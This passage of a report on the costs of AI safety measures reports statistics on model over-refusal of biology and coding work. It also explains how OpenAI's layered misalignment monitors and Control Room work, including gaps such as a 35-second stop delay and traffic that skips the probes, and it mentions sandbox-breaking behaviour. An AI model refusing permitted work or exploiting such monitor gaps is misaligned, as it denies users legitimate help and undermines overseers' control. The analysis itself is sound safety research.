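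LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 and found that it refused almost every task about pathogens but none about model organisms, such as zebrafish and mice. The refusal rate also depended on the program used to run the model. On one benchmark, it was 49.3% with one program and 16.8% with another. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. The chance of a refusal therefore seems to depend on what the model has already read and written, as well as on the latest request.

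### Changes to the safeguards after launch

Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so each test result applies only to the safeguards in force on the date of the test. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective at frontier AI development in an estimated 0.03% of traffic without telling the user. Outside testers would have had no reliable way to identify the affected answers. After complaints, Anthropic made its first change within 48 hours, switching to a visible fallback and warning that this would cause more false positives.

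Anthropic made a larger change on 1 July, when it brought Fable 5 back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. It had suspended both models on 12 June because of US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The company Mercor tested Fable 5 in June and again after its return. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from the records of running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on tasks that involved connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional services work, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 in June.

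This is the best independent evidence of how much a safeguard reduced performance for Fable 5's users, because the same company tested the model before and after the change. The first test already included Anthropic's original classifiers, so the 10-point drop measures only the effect of tightening them. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so the drop also reflects that model's answers.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, mainly because Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about health and education. The remaining flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

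Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. The alignment tax is broader, because it also includes legitimate work that Anthropic blocks on purpose. On one of LatchBio's drug-development benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and it refused all of the company's long tasks. Many of those refusals would not count as false positives, but they would still prevent a biologist from using the model for that work.

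Blocks became less common again with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing in its own products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. These are relative reductions, so the share of requests that Fable 5.2 still blocks can't be calculated from them alone. By then, cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. A tester that qualified could, in principle, run the missing comparison by giving Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same tasks on the same day.

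## Extra training compute

Safety work can increase the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability in two ways. A developer may run extra training on a finished pretrained model, and the compute for that is easy to count. Or the developer may change pretraining or the design of the network so that the same compute produces a less capable model. Researchers have to infer the lost capability by comparing the model with a baseline.

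### Compute added after pretraining

The best-known figures date from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
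| RLHF with pretraining data | 60 | 1.6% |

The two alignment runs together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. That figure excludes experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that the total cost, including those runs and data collection, was only a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. Leike's guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost is much higher, presumably because it includes people's time.

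These figures are a poor guide to current models. Many developers now add long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which can take far more compute than InstructGPT's RLHF did. Most of that compute pays for capability, so only part of it belongs in the alignment tax:

safety overhead = (post-training compute ÷ pretraining compute) × share of post-training spent on safety

A large post-training budget doesn't imply a large alignment tax, because safety training may use only a small share of it. Suppose a hypothetical company's post-training uses half as much compute as its pretraining, and 5% of that post-training compute goes to safety examples. The overhead is then 2.5% of pretraining compute, or 1.7% of all training compute.

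*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 4 billion tokens from Olmo 3's instruction data, or 0.7% as many. The paper counts 150,000 safety examples among the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations, or 7%. (The breakdown given earlier has only 60,000, apparently because it covers two safety datasets and this count includes a third.) If safety examples are of average length, training on them took about 0.05% as much compute as pretraining.

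That estimate leaves out preference training, where about a tenth of the pairs concerned safety. These models also had no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A commercial developer could easily spend a larger share. Still, teaching refusals can take very little compute. Huang and colleagues' safety fine-tuning took at most two GPU-hours.

### How to calculate a compute penalty

The compute penalty is the extra training compute a safer model needs to reach the performance of the baseline. To estimate it, researchers use a scaling law, a formula fitted to models trained with different amounts of compute. A common form is:

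L = a × C^(−β)

C is the training compute, and a and β are constants. L is the reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more training could remove. If a safety method raises L by a fraction x, the developer has to multiply the compute by this factor to bring it back down:

(1 + x)^(1/β)

If β is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, making up for a 1% higher reducible loss takes 22% more compute (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). With β at 0.1, it would take about 10% more. A difference in loss that looks negligible can therefore correspond to a lot of extra compute, and a modest compute penalty is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

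*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the penalty as how much less compute the baseline would have needed to match the safer model. If the safer model used 100 units of compute and the baseline could match it with 62, the penalty is 38%. To match a baseline trained with 100 units, the safer model would need 100/62 = 1.61 times its compute, or 61% more, assuming that both models improve with compute at the same rate. The two definitions nearly agree when the penalty is small, since a reported 5% means 5.3% more compute, but they differ widely when it is large, as with 38% and 61% here.

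### Four methods and their costs

Four recent methods change pretraining or the network itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* added text about well-behaved AI systems. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, confined knowledge of biology to parameters that they could delete after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built networks that are easier to inspect, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

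| Method | Model size | Safety result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Accuracy on biothreat questions fell from 43% to 35% (chance is 25%) | 0.83% more compute |
| Added text (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 6.9 billion parameters | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | About 1% more training text; benchmark average 2–4 points lower |
| Removable parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | Biology as poor as with 1% of the baseline's compute | Reported penalty of 5% on general knowledge and 38% on related sciences |
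| Sparse networks (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100–1,000 times the compute |

The safety results measure different things, so the table can't show which method improves safety most for its extra compute. Filtering and deletion remove knowledge, the added text changes how the model behaves, and a sparse network may behave no better than an ordinary one.

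### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in two steps. A program first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". This step takes very little compute, and it cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small language model trained as a classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain biothreat-related knowledge.

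The 0.83% overhead covers the whole process. Preparing the classifier took about 70% of it, mainly to run other language models that labeled and rewrote example documents, and running the classifier on the training text took the rest. The percentage is relative to the number of operations the training run actually performed, including calculations it repeated to save memory. Relative to the standard estimate for a model of this size, which leaves out the repeats, the overhead would be about 1.2%.

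Filtering did little harm to general performance. The average over four tests rose from 56.1% to 57.4% with this filter, though nearly all of that gain came from Lambada, a language-prediction test, and the MMLU score fell by one point. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood less than a tenth as much. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

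Filters can also remove harmless text by mistake. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has 44% precision when it catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would keep more of that harmless text but let more dangerous text through.

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, is meant to tolerate such mistakes. In each layer of the network, they reserve a few components for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 other units. Training then works as follows:

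- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved components.
- A tenth of the other text trains the network with these components switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- The remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved components to zero. They say the method works with bad labels because the model still uses the reserved components on unlabelled biology text, so most of what it learns from that text ends up there.

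They tested this on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text, and compared it with two filters. The table shows the penalties as they define them. A high figure for biology means successful removal, while high figures in the other columns are unwanted side effects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
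| Filtering out related sciences too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters' penalties for general knowledge are negative because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones saw more history, geography and culture. This can't easily explain the whole gain, because removing 3.7% of the text leaves room for only 3.8% more of everything else, while the simpler filter's gain was equal to that from 10% more compute. The model may also have had spare capacity because it didn't have to learn biology. The conversion from loss to compute could also be wrong by several percentage points, in which case the 5% penalty, which the paper gives as 6% elsewhere, is uncertain too. With β at 0.05, a 5% penalty corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.25%.

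The simpler filter is also a useful baseline, because a developer who wants to remove biology knowledge would probably choose between these methods. On general knowledge, the model with removable parameters matched an ordinary model trained with 0.95 units of compute, and the filtered model matched one trained with 1.10 units. The model with removable parameters would therefore need about 16% more compute (1.10 ÷ 0.95) to match the filtered model, which is much more than the headline figure.

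The extra compute added little resistance to retraining. The deleted knowledge came back after 350 steps, compared with 325 for the simpler filter and 350 for the stricter one. All three lasted far longer than RMU, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model and failed after 50 steps.

The clearest advantage is with mislabelled data. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

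The compute penalty was also higher in the Spanish experiment. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the final model performed about as well in English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. An earlier version of the technique did much worse on Wikipedia, where its final model performed about as well as the simpler filter's model had after 20% of its training. A compute penalty measured for one version of a method on one dataset may be a poor guide to the penalty for another version or dataset.

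A single run can produce two models, one with biology knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everybody else. This may save compute, since training them separately would take nearly twice as much. But in the main version of the method, the model learned biology very inefficiently even before that knowledge was deleted, with a reported penalty of 85%. Shilov and colleagues reduced the penalty by letting biology text change more of the network, although this made the deletion less thorough.

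### Adding text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* starts from the idea that language models may learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI, much of which describes deception and attempts to seize power. The researchers had several language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice and behaves well. They added these documents to the training data, making up about 1% of the total, then asked the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

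Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% in scenarios that resemble the added documents, and from 40% to 6% in a separate set with no matching documents. After every model went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the ordinary model made 34% misaligned choices and the one with added text made 9%, when both had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. These are simple questions with two options, and a model that picks the right action when answering them may not take it in practice.

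Training on the added text increased compute by about 1%, and generating the text also took compute. The text came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If a model with 32 billion parameters had written all of it, at about two operations per parameter for each token, generation would have taken 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is another 1.1% of the compute O'Brien and colleagues report for a model of the same size and training length. The true figure is uncertain because several models wrote the documents, some smaller and some of undisclosed size.

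The loss in performance was probably a bigger drawback than the extra compute. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%. The largest drops were 11 points each, on ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and PIQA (physical common sense). Instruction following did not change. The paper calls the tax minimal, but a loss of 11 points on two tests would matter to many customers if it were real. Some of the loss may be due to chance, because each model was trained only once and the one with added text was also trained on its ordinary data in a different order.

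Developers may not need to include the text about well-behaved AI from the start of pretraining. Another version was made by training the finished pretrained model on one billion more tokens, about 0.2% of the original training total. Half of these tokens were about well-behaved AI and half were ordinary text. After post-training, this version made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the text was present throughout. Its benchmark average was 47%, two points below the baseline, but its MMLU score fell further, from 53% to 47%. Adding the text late also lets developers try several mixtures without repeating all of pretraining.

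### Networks that are easier to inspect

In an ordinary language model, almost every unit connects to many others, which makes it hard to work out how the model produces an answer. Gao and colleagues forced most of these connections to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand. For each of 20 simple Python programming tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task.

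Some of these circuits are small enough for a person to follow completely. One determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero parameters can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

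A network with very few working connections needs 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of an ordinary model with similar capability. This is partly because the computer calculates a change for every connection at each training step, including those it then sets back to zero, so training the network takes about as much compute as it would if all its connections were working.

Hardware is the other obstacle. Graphics processors get most of their speed from special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in these units and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The zeros in a sparse network are scattered, so a program must either skip them using the slower part of the chip or multiply many of them in the fast units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but believe that sparse networks can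 never match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

They therefore don't propose to build commercial models this way. One of their aims is to build a series of sparse models for research, up to the level of GPT-3. If the ratio stayed the same, matching GPT-3 would take between 364,000 and 3.6 million petaflop/s-days. They also trained small sparse networks alongside an ordinary model, with a translation between the two at each layer. Researchers could then study the sparse network and use what they learned to change the ordinary model. The company could keep selling the efficient model and would pay only for training the sparse one. The results are preliminary.

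### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones companies sell. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs each used about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Training GPT-3 took tens of thousands of times as much compute as training Shilov and colleagues' largest model.

The compute overhead of filtering should fall as models grow, because the compute needed to filter the data grows with the amount of text, while the compute needed for training grows with the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. With ten times the text and ten times the parameters, O'Brien and colleagues' filter would add about 0.03% instead of 0.83%. But a larger model may need a better filter. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly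 constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed percentage of a growing dataset would eventually let through too many harmful documents to provide the same safety.

The penalty for removable parameters is harder to extrapolate. It stays constant only if the safer model and the baseline improve with compute at exactly the same rate. Suppose β is 0.05 for the baseline and 0.049 for the safer model, and the developer increases the compute 50,000-fold. The compute needed to match the baseline then grows by an additional factor of:

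50,000^(0.05/0.049 − 1) = 1.25

An initial penalty of 5% would become 31%. If the safer model's exponent were 0.051 instead, the penalty would turn into a saving of 15%. An experiment with a few small models could not reliably detect such a small difference in the exponent. Shilov and colleagues fitted their scaling law to four baseline models, the largest with 254 million parameters, but calculated the penalties only at that size. They found that less unlabelled knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging for safety, but it isn't evidence about the compute penalty, and they describe their results as a proof of concept.

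The overhead of added text depends on whether a larger model needs the same number of documents or the same percentage, which *Alignment Pretraining* lists as an open question. A fixed number would soon become negligible as training runs grow, while a fixed 1% of a very large run would take substantial compute and require far more writing.

Better estimates would require training models of several sizes, each with and without the safety method, and repeating the runs to measure chance variation. *Alignment Pretraining* could not repeat its pretraining runs because each took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

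## Extra inference compute and latency

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model answers. A safeguard that uses little compute per answer can therefore become expensive on a popular model.

Safety measures can add inference compute in several ways, and they don't all slow the reply to the same degree.

| Source of the cost | Extra compute | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
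| Longer reasoning | Grows with the number of extra tokens | Grows with the number of extra tokens |
| Extra samples, from which the system picks the safest | Multiplies with the number of samples | Small if the model writes them at the same time |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Depends on the classifier's size and how much text it reads | From nothing to the classifier's whole running time |
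| Models that monitor other models | Depends on how much they read and how long they reason | None if they work after the reply |

Longer reasoning delays the reply because a language model generates one token at a time. Eight samples generated in parallel take about eight times the compute of one, but the delay is only as long as the slowest sample takes.

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a classifier with 2% of the main model's parameters that processes every token once adds about 2% to the inference compute. An activation probe, a small classifier that detects patterns in the main model's internal activity, uses much less compute because it reuses calculations the model has already done. A research digest on LessWrong, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), reports that probes use orders of magnitude less compute than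 classifiers that are themselves language models. It also reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems in which a probe checks the traffic first.

Anthropic's 2025 constitutional classifiers screen inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and Anthropic reported that they added 23.7% to inference compute. In their 2026 successor, a probe checks each exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic found that this used about one-fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier that reads every exchange.

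### Why latency needs its own measurement

Two safeguards with the same compute overhead can delay a response by very different amounts. A check that runs alongside the model adds little delay, while one that has to finish first adds its whole duration.

Suppose a model takes 0.5 seconds to read a prompt and produce its first token, then 10 seconds to write the rest of the reply. An input classifier takes 0.2 seconds. An output classifier either checks the text as the model writes it or takes 0.4 seconds to check the finished reply. If the classifiers read the same text in each case, the extra compute is about the same in the last three rows of this table.

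| Arrangement | User sees first token after | User has full reply after |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Both checks run alongside the model | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Input check finishes first, output check runs alongside | 0.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Input check finishes first, output check holds back the whole reply | 11.1 s | 11.1 s |

The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the beginning of the reply. The strictest arrangement adds 10.6 seconds to this wait but only 0.6 seconds to the time for the full reply. Someone chatting with the model would notice the 10.6 seconds because they could otherwise have started reading, but a program that needs the complete reply before continuing would be delayed by only 0.6 seconds.

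For the input check, the two arrangements follow simple formulas. If g is the model's own time to first token and c is the duration of the check, then:

time to first token, check first = c + g

time to first token, check alongside = the larger of c and g

Running a classifier alongside the model adds no latency as long as the classifier is faster than the model. It wastes some compute, because the model starts work on requests that the classifier then blocks. An output classifier run this way may also let the user see the beginning of a reply before stopping it.

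The average delay can be short even when some users wait much longer. Suppose that 98% of input checks take 0.2 seconds, but 2% take 3 seconds because the classifier is busy. If the check must finish before the model starts, the average delay is only 0.26 seconds, but one user in 50 waits 3 seconds. Engineers often measure these slow cases by the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests get through, which is 3 seconds here. Running the check alongside the model reduces the average delay to 0.05 seconds, but the 99th percentile only falls to 2.5 seconds.

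The slowest cases matter more for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. If each request independently has a 2% chance of a slow check, an agent that makes 100 requests has an 87% chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.98^100). Safeguards that send suspicious cases to a larger model also produce uneven delays if the reply has to wait for the result, since most requests need only the quick check.

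### Checks that run after the answer

A monitor can avoid delaying the user by reading the agent's work afterwards. In March 2026, OpenAI had a system that reviewed its internal coding agents after their sessions ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The monitor was built with the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the agents' reasoning and tool use. Such a system can use a lot of compute without adding latency, but it can't stop an action the agent has already taken.

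For these monitors, the delay to measure is how long an agent can keep working before somebody can stop it. OpenAI later began checking sooner after an agent acts. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, by October OpenAI was reviewing its largest reinforcement-learning runs and its internal coding traffic at the end of each turn, and was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. More frequent checks shorten the delay but may use more compute.

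Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November to halt research jobs, involves a similar compromise. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To handle the volume of requests, OpenAI uses a cache, which presumably stores recent permissions for a short time. As a result, a job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the system denies all research inference requests, so researchers have to wait until it is working again.

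The 35 seconds are the delay in stopping a job and don't measure how much Control Room slows an ordinary request. Measuring that would require running the same requests with the check on and off, and reporting the 99th percentile latency as well as the average.

### OpenAI's 20% estimate

The most prominent estimate of monitoring's compute overhead comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which put it at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". OpenAI added that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, but gave no range.

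The monitoring works in stages. Probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators check the agent's actions, and any reasoning available to them, for signs of problems such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

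In August, OpenAI required this monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, the requirement covered all inference with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the requirement as covering all inference with Astra, which is broader than what OpenAI wrote.

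The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. The compute is still unavailable for other work, so OpenAI has to either buy more or do less research with what it has.

OpenAI extended the monitoring when it released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring then covered all of the model's tool-using inference for outside customers, "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. The spokesperson's statement was about internal research, so it doesn't show who pays for monitoring customers' requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. The 20% estimate is older than both extensions and may not describe the later system.

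### From monitored compute to total compute

Two news articles are inconsistent about what the 20% is a percentage of. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first gives the base correctly, then describes the monitoring as using a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but its headline refers to 20% of companies' resources.

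To convert the figure, let m be the share of a company's compute that went to the monitored inference before monitoring began, and let v be the monitoring overhead, here 0.20. Monitoring then adds vm to the original total, so its share of the new total is:

share of total compute = vm / (1 + vm)

| Monitored inference as a share of original compute | Increase in total compute | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
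|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

Even a cluster that ran nothing but monitored inference would use only a sixth of its compute for monitoring. If the company can't buy more chips, the last column is also the share of its previous work that it has to give up.

The same conversion applies within a reinforcement-learning run, where only generating the answers counts as inference. If generation takes 60% of the run's compute, a 20% overhead on generation adds 12% to the run's total compute.

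The Next Web points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. This suggests that the share is not trivial, but "a lot" could describe any row of the table except perhaps the first. Because the monitoring has spread to more uses, m has probably grown since August. The monitoring could therefore use more compute in total even if OpenAI has made it more efficient.

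### Why the overhead varies between workloads

OpenAI described a later version of the system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This version has four layers, numbered from 0. Press reports give enough detail to show why a single percentage can't describe every workload.

Layer 0 consists of the probes, which OpenAI sets to catch as many problems as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A model in layer 1 then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history and run code. In layer 3, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the system compares the transcript of a sensitive job with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Each layer uses more compute per case than the last but should receive fewer cases.

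OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, in case they missed something. The overhead, as a percentage of the monitored inference compute, is then roughly:

overhead = p + [ f + 0.05(1 − f) ] × r + i

Here p is the overhead of the probes, f is the share of activity they flag, r is the overhead of reviewing everything in layer 1, and i is the overhead of the later investigations. In an invented example, p is 0.1%, f is 2%, r is 30% and i is 0.5%. Layer 1 then reviews 6.9% of the activity, and the total overhead is 2.7%. More than half of that overhead comes from the random checks.

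But NDTV Profit reports that the largest reinforcement-learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. With the same invented figures, their overhead would be 30.5%, or 11 times as much. An average such as 20% would then depend mainly on how much of the monitored work skipped the probes. OpenAI may have started skipping them after August, when it described probes that ran on every token.

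The compute needed for a review also depends on how much earlier text the reviewer rereads. Suppose an agent takes ten turns of equal length, and the reviewer checks each one. The reviewer reads ten turns' worth of text in total if it reads only the latest turn each time, but 55 turns' worth (1 + 2 + … + 10) if it reads the entire history each time, unless it can reuse earlier calculations. Long tasks can therefore have a higher percentage overhead than short ones with the same reviewer.

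### The monitorability tax

Monitors work better when the model writes down the reasoning behind its actions. A developer can therefore also use extra compute on the model that does the work, to make it easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. The full study is *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025).

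They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. Their measure multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, while random guessing scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the measure doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

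Across 13 evaluations, longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. In theory, larger models are harder to monitor, because they do more computation for each token and so can do more of their thinking without it appearing in the text.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to about 100 times. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long it reasons, and compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on three capability tests. A smaller model that reasoned longer could match the score of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute overall.

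Inference compute depends on both the model's size and the number of tokens it processes. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. A model with 25 billion parameters that needs 8,000 tokens for the same task uses 4 × 10¹⁴, or twice as many. A monitor with 10 billion parameters that reads every token once uses 0.2 × 10¹⁴ operations on the shorter output and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ on the longer one. Including the monitor, the smaller model therefore takes about 2.5 times as much compute as the larger one.

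Latency can increase even more. If the large model writes 50 tokens per second and the small one 100, the reply takes 80 seconds instead of 20. OpenAI mentions that the extra time may affect a developer's decision but does not include it in the comparison.

OpenAI uses *monitorability tax* in two senses, which a set of invented scores can separate.

| Option | Inference compute | Capability score | Monitorability |
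|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short reasoning | 1 | 70 | 0.60 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 2 | 73 | 0.70 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 70 | 0.80 |

The small model has the same capability as the first row but needs twice the compute. It uses the same compute as the second row but scores three points lower. OpenAI's post first uses the term for the extra compute and later for the lost capability, which it describes as small. Guan and colleagues also use it for the lost capability in their list of findings.

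Which sense is right depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A company that would have sold the large model with short reasoning uses all the extra compute for the sake of monitoring. If it would have spent that compute on longer reasoning anyway, it gives up only the three points, and only in that case is it fair to call the tax small.

The result also comes from a narrow experiment. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability differed noticeably from the others', perhaps by chance. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the reinforcement learning. If a small model performs worse on unfamiliar tasks, the tax on those tasks would be larger, and on some of them extra reasoning might never close the gap.

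### Spending the compute elsewhere

A developer can improve monitoring without changing the main model by giving the monitor more compute. Guan and colleagues found that larger, more capable monitors generally did better, and that reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer. Extra compute helped a monitor more when it could read the main model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers, so compute used for the main model's reasoning and compute used for the monitor are partly complementary.

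The operator can also ask the model a follow-up question after it has answered, such as whether it meaningfully used a hint, and let the monitor read the resulting reasoning. In preliminary tests, follow-up questions improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. The operator can reserve them for cases that need a closer look. If 2% of replies lead to a follow-up, and each follow-up uses half as much compute as the original reply, the overhead is 1% of inference compute. The user has to wait only if the system holds back the answer during the follow-up.

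Training may replace some of this extra inference compute. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model's written reasoning to keep more information about its eventual output. The method improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, even in models whose monitorability had not been deliberately damaged beforehand. A developer would run this training once per model, whereas longer reasoning adds compute to every answer. If the training used as much compute as longer reasoning adds over a million replies, for example, it would save compute after the millionth reply, provided that it improves monitoring as much as the longer reasoning does and leaves the model equally capable.

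## Company records of human labour and delay

Compute figures don't include the labour or time that safety work requires. Evidence on both comes mainly from companies' own papers and blog posts, which are less detailed than benchmark results and harder to check.

### The labellers behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test on recognising and responding to sensitive requests. The researchers then trained those selected, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, so labelling also took researchers' time.

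| Training stage | Prompts | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | Write a good answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Rank four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | None, because the reward model scores the answers |

Ranking K answers to one prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave between 198,000 and about 1.2 million pairs, although pairs from the same ranking overlap, so the reward model learns less from them than it would from independent pairs.

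To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second person would often have preferred a different answer. Having three people rank every set of answers would have roughly tripled this part of the wage bill.

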